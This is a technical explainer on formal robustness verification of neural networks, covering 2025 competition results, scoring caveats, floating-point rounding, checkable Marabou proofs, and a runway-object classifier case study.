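At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN certified 125 of the 200 difficult ViT instances (62.5%), PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. α,β-CROWN certified a similar share, 58%, of the CIFAR-100 images it did not refute, although the CIFAR-100 networks have at least 30 times as many parameters as the ViT networks. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that attention greatly reduces the size of network a verifier can handle.

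Attention layers are less of an obstacle when there are few inputs. The five-input image generators described above include some vision transformers, and three tools decided every instance.

### Text and language models

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Verifiers for language models usually take a small ball around one or more embeddings as the neighbourhood, which is convenient because the ball is continuous, like a range of pixel values. A certificate for the ball doesn't guarantee robustness to rewording, because a synonym's embedding may lie well outside the ball and most points inside it don't correspond to any word.

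The safeNLP benchmark defines its neighbourhoods differently. It uses sentences from two datasets, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. Variants of each sentence come from changing its letters and words and from paraphrasing it with a language model. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns all the versions into embeddings. The neighbourhood is the smallest box in 30-dimensional space that contains these embeddings.

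α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds each, certifying 433 and refuting 647. But the network it verified is only the small classifier that reads the embeddings, with 128 hidden neurons. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. A refutation is also weaker than it sounds, because the point that changes the class may not be the embedding of any sentence.

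No benchmark in the 2025 competition required a proof about a complete language model. For large models, the practical options are randomised smoothing and similar methods with probabilistic guarantees.

### Why competition scores may not apply elsewhere

The competing teams help to choose the problems, so these tend to be ones that at least one existing tool can handle. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 25 benchmarks, and the competing teams voted on which to include in the main track. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a score on the controller stability benchmark, which its own team had proposed. But the tool also did well on other teams' benchmarks, so this doesn't mean that the selection was unfair.

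Every benchmark has the same weight, so a single instance counts for more in a small benchmark. In 2025, one answer on the control benchmark with 12 instances was worth 8.3 points to a tool, while one answer on safeNLP was worth less than 0.1. NNV therefore finished ahead of nnenum despite having about 500 fewer credited answers. Under the more tolerant check of counterexamples, nnenum finished ahead.

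Teams may also adjust their tools to each benchmark. NNV, for example, uses a different sequence of methods depending on the network. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no such tuning. Teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, but many benchmarks return from year to year. A tool run with its default settings on a new network may perform worse than the competition results suggest.

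The organisers often don't know the correct answer, so they accept a tool's report that an instance is robust unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox benefits from this rule. It samples the network, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports robustness if it finds no violation. Its developer openly describes these positive answers as unsound. On safeNLP, it reported 795 instances as robust. If α,β-CROWN's answers are correct, only 433 are, so at least 362 of SobolBox's must be wrong. Under the stricter check of counterexamples, SobolBox received only 21 penalties and scored 64 out of a possible 100 points. Under the more tolerant check, it received 403 penalties and scored zero.

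Benchmarks with known answers help expose such errors. In 2025, SoundnessBench contained 50 instances, each with a hidden counterexample that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 instances as robust and CORA 18, yet both still earned points for these answers under the stricter check. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables each into networks, much like the hardness proofs described earlier. Three tools solved all 100 instances. PyRAT and nnenum each completed only nine of the 50 that required a proof.

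The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the neighbourhood. If rounding makes its output miss the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points. However, the organisers can't use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers can both score.

The results of the best single tool can also understate how much can be certified. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reports that the leading verifiers complement each other and that none consistently beats the rest. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not. Someone who cannot certify an input with one verifier may therefore succeed with a second, provided that both are sound.

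## When can a valid certificate still mislead?

A certificate covers a network computed with exact arithmetic, and only for inputs in a precisely defined neighbourhood. The network in use rounds its numbers, and its inputs may differ from the original in ways the neighbourhood leaves out. A correct proof may therefore not cover the errors that matter to the people who rely on the network.

### Rounding in the deployed program

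Most neural-network software uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a program rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Every neuron computes a sum, and different software may add the terms in different orders. ONNX, the file format for networks in the verification competition, doesn't specify the order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the same file can therefore give different outputs on different machines. A proof over real numbers is not guaranteed to hold for any program that runs the file.

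Rounding can also break a property that a verifier relies on. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that uses the value at the right-hand end of a range as the upper bound can therefore set that bound slightly too low.

Rounding errors are most likely to make a certificate unreliable when its margin is very small. For the two-input network at r = 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, while the program's rounding errors add up to less than a millionth. At r = 1.2499999 the network is still robust, but the smallest margin is 0.0000002, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 2.5.

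When Manino and colleagues translated competition problems into C programs, a few verdicts changed. For two of the 208 problems with known counterexamples, none of the recorded counterexamples worked in the C version. They had no similar way to check the problems that verifiers had reported as safe. Researchers have also built networks that verifiers wrongly certify as robust.

### Verifying the code itself

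Software verifiers analyse a program's source code, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers determined the expected answers in advance, in the simplest cases by trying every possible 32-bit input. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

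| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Wrongly declared safe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC solved the most problems, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong. These were all false alarms, which waste time but don't certify anything unsafe. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it classified unsafe programs as safe.

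Bit-exact analysis is far slower than analysis over real numbers. The average tool solved 42% of the problems on single layers with two to ten values, but less than 10% on every group of complete networks. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC gave the most correct answers, but every complete network it proved safe had fewer than 1,000 parameters. Competition verifiers that assume real numbers can certify networks with millions of parameters.

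### Outward rounding and a safety allowance

A verifier also rounds when it calculates bounds. With outward rounding, it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value stays between them. In the first sum above, 100,000,000 + 1 lies between the 32-bit numbers 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves a range from 0 to 8, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the program's answer, 0.

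In the other order, every step is exact and the range contains only 1. This range is correct for the mathematical network but excludes the 0 that a program using the first order returns. Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed program only if the verifier follows its order of operations or allows for every possible order. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT maintains floating-point soundness, while α,β-CROWN runs with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

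Another remedy is to require the smallest margin to exceed a safety allowance instead of zero. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in any order is at most about

(n − 1) · 0.00000006 · (sum of the numbers' absolute values).

The worst-case rounding error from adding 1,000 numbers of size 1 in single precision is about 0.06. If the margin were just such a sum, a calculated lower bound above 0.06 would prove it positive. In a deep network, the allowance for rounding must also cover errors from earlier layers, which later weights can magnify, so a provable allowance may be larger than the margin. A small fixed allowance without such a proof makes a false certificate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

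Enumeration, as in the collision-avoidance example, doesn't have this problem, but its result applies only to the tested program on hardware that rounds the same way.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on the software benchmark, largely because of a mistake in one algorithm. ESBMC's developers noticed the mistake only after the benchmark's first release. Competitions can penalize such an error only if another tool finds a counterexample.

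Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network, but a claim of robustness needs a written proof, which a separate and much simpler program can check. Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splitting, can produce such proofs. Each proof is a tree that records the splits, with a short calculation for every final case.

The two-input network at r = 1 shows what the calculation looks like. In the case where both neurons are on, an adversarial example would have to satisfy

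h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1.

Adding the two equations gives h1 + h2 = 2·x1. Doubling the last condition shows that this is at most 2, which contradicts the first condition. The proof only has to contain the number that multiplies each condition, and the checker repeats the addition. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

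Some steps use the ReLU function instead of linear conditions. For example, z2 ≤ 2 implies h2 ≤ 2, which closes the case z1 ≤ 0 without another split. Marabou records each such deduction as a lemma with its own list of multipliers. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), proofs can become very large because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

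Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shorten the proofs in two steps in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, presented in January 2026. The first step works backwards from each contradiction and deletes the lemmas that the contradiction doesn't depend on. The second uses any slack in the contradiction to drop more lemmas. In the example above, 2 falls short of 2.5 by 0.5, so the contradiction would still hold if dropping a lemma loosened the bound by only 0.3.

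The table shows averages for four benchmarks with both steps. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists, with one list for each lemma and each final case.

| Benchmark | Proof size, before → after | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 3 s | 87 → 93 s |
| CORA (MNIST images) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
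| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |

On the CORA benchmark, checking a full proof took longer than finding it. Each proof rules out only one of the nine competing digits, so certifying an image takes nine proofs. Based on the average times after the proofs were shortened, each image would need about four hours of verification and 40 minutes of checking.

Shorter proofs also need less memory. On 180 ACAS Xu problems with a 16 GB memory limit, the original method ran out of memory 57 times and completed 82 proofs. With the first step alone, Marabou never ran out of memory and completed 107 proofs.

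The method still works only for fairly small networks. It also doesn't yet cover bounds from abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation and zonotopes. Isac and colleagues expect adding these bounds to be harder because the proofs would also have to justify the relaxations of the activation functions.

The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it can make rounding errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic, which makes checking slower. Its developers proved the checker's core correct with a theorem prover. *PICID* (2025) instead translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a general proof format for SMT solvers.

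A checked proof protects against errors in the verifier, but it still applies to the ideal mathematical network rather than the deployed implementation. Isac and colleagues describe modelling that implementation as an open challenge for the whole field.

### What a norm ball leaves out

Even an exact proof about the deployed program covers only the chosen neighbourhood. Norm balls are convenient for calculation, but they measure the size of a change by the differences in individual pixels, which can differ greatly from how large the change seems to a person.

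Suppose a 28 × 28 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 28 pixels from one extreme to the other. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √28, about 5.3. A person would hardly notice the shift, but the shifted image lies far outside the neighbourhoods that verifiers usually certify. A sticker or a new object in the scene can also change a few pixels completely.

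Making the ball larger creates the opposite problem, because it may include images whose true class is different. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning seven black pixels white moves it only about 2.6, and may add the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7. An L2 ball large enough to include the brighter image would then also include the 7, and a certificate for that ball would prove that the network classifies the 7 as a 1.

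At an L∞ radius of 0.5, every image's neighbourhood contains the same grey image, with all pixels at 0.5. A classifier can give this grey image only one class, so it cannot be robust at this radius for two images that it classifies differently.

A neighbourhood can instead describe a particular kind of change, such as a change in brightness. A verifier can do this by adding a layer in front of the network that computes the altered image from a few variables. Brightness needs only one variable, b, which is added to every pixel, so the neighbourhood is a line through the space of images rather than a ball.

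### A runway-object classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used this technique on a prototype network from Airbus. The network classifies images taken from an aircraft on the ground as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLUs, and its inputs are greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly.

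The researchers used Marabou to test three kinds of change. Noise changes each pixel independently within an L∞ ball. Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by a common factor, so a 50% contrast change allows any factor from 0.5 to 1.5. The noise and brightness results exclude 48 images whose analysis exceeded an 80-hour limit.

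| Permitted change | Images | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 90% | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
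| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 194 | 371 | 532 |

The same network can look robust or fragile depending on which input changes the certificate covers. Marabou certified 87% of the images for brightness changes of up to 0.5, but only 21% for noise of up to 0.05.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The difference comes partly from the definitions. Noise of up to 0.05 includes every brightness change of up to 0.05, and many patterns in which the 1,024 pixels change independently. It also includes the worst possible pattern, which a camera sensor is very unlikely to produce by chance. The 325 refuted images show that harmful patterns exist, but not that the network often fails on grainy images.

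The brightness and contrast certificates are also narrower than their names suggest, because they cover only changes that alter every pixel by the same rule. A change in the weather can add shadows, reflections and rain, which affect some pixels differently from others. None of the neighbourhoods includes a different viewing angle or a second object. The certificates apply to the 32 × 32 image, not to the 224 × 224 image that the system reduces to produce it.

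Elboher and colleagues did not have to run Marabou for every size of change they tested, because a certificate for a large change also covers smaller ones, and a counterexample to a small change also refutes robustness to larger ones. They inferred 59% of the noise and brightness results this way, but still needed 13,231 runs.

### Certifying new inputs at run time

The results for the 1,097 test images don't guarantee anything about the next image from the camera, unless it lies in one of the certified neighbourhoods. If new images resemble the test images, certified accuracy helps predict how often certification will succeed, but each new image needs its own certificate, which the system must compute while running.

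Such a certificate is useful even if something has already altered the image. Suppose noise has changed each pixel by at most 0.05, and the system certifies the altered image at an L∞ radius of 0.05. The original image lies within that radius, so the system can conclude, without access to the original, that the network would have given it the same class.

The runway study shows how long this can take with a complete verifier. The times are averages for the queries that Marabou decided.

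| Permitted change | Time for a proof | Time for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, up to 10% | 19 s | 20 s |
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 80 s | 50 s |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 315 s | 51 s |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,887 s | 51 s |

An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second would travel about 800 metres during the average brightness proof and more than 3 kilometres during the average proof for noise of up to 0.05. Elboher and colleagues allowed up to 6.25 hours for a single query. A faster verifier might reduce these times, but a system that must respond within a fraction of a second also needs a guaranteed maximum time.

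Interval propagation, 1-Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing are better suited to this task because the amount of computation they need per image is predictable. But the first two usually require a specially trained network, and smoothing typically runs the network thousands of times per image.

The system also needs a plan for images it can't certify, such as asking the pilot to decide. At a noise level of 0.05, Marabou failed to certify 79% of the 1,097 images, all of which the network had classified correctly. A system that accepted only certified answers would have passed that 79% to the pilot.

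A certificate also doesn't show that the network's answer is right. Elboher and colleagues had the correct labels for their test images, so they could leave out the 197 that the network misclassified. A system on a moving aircraft has no such labels, so it could certify the answer "no object" when a person is on the runway.
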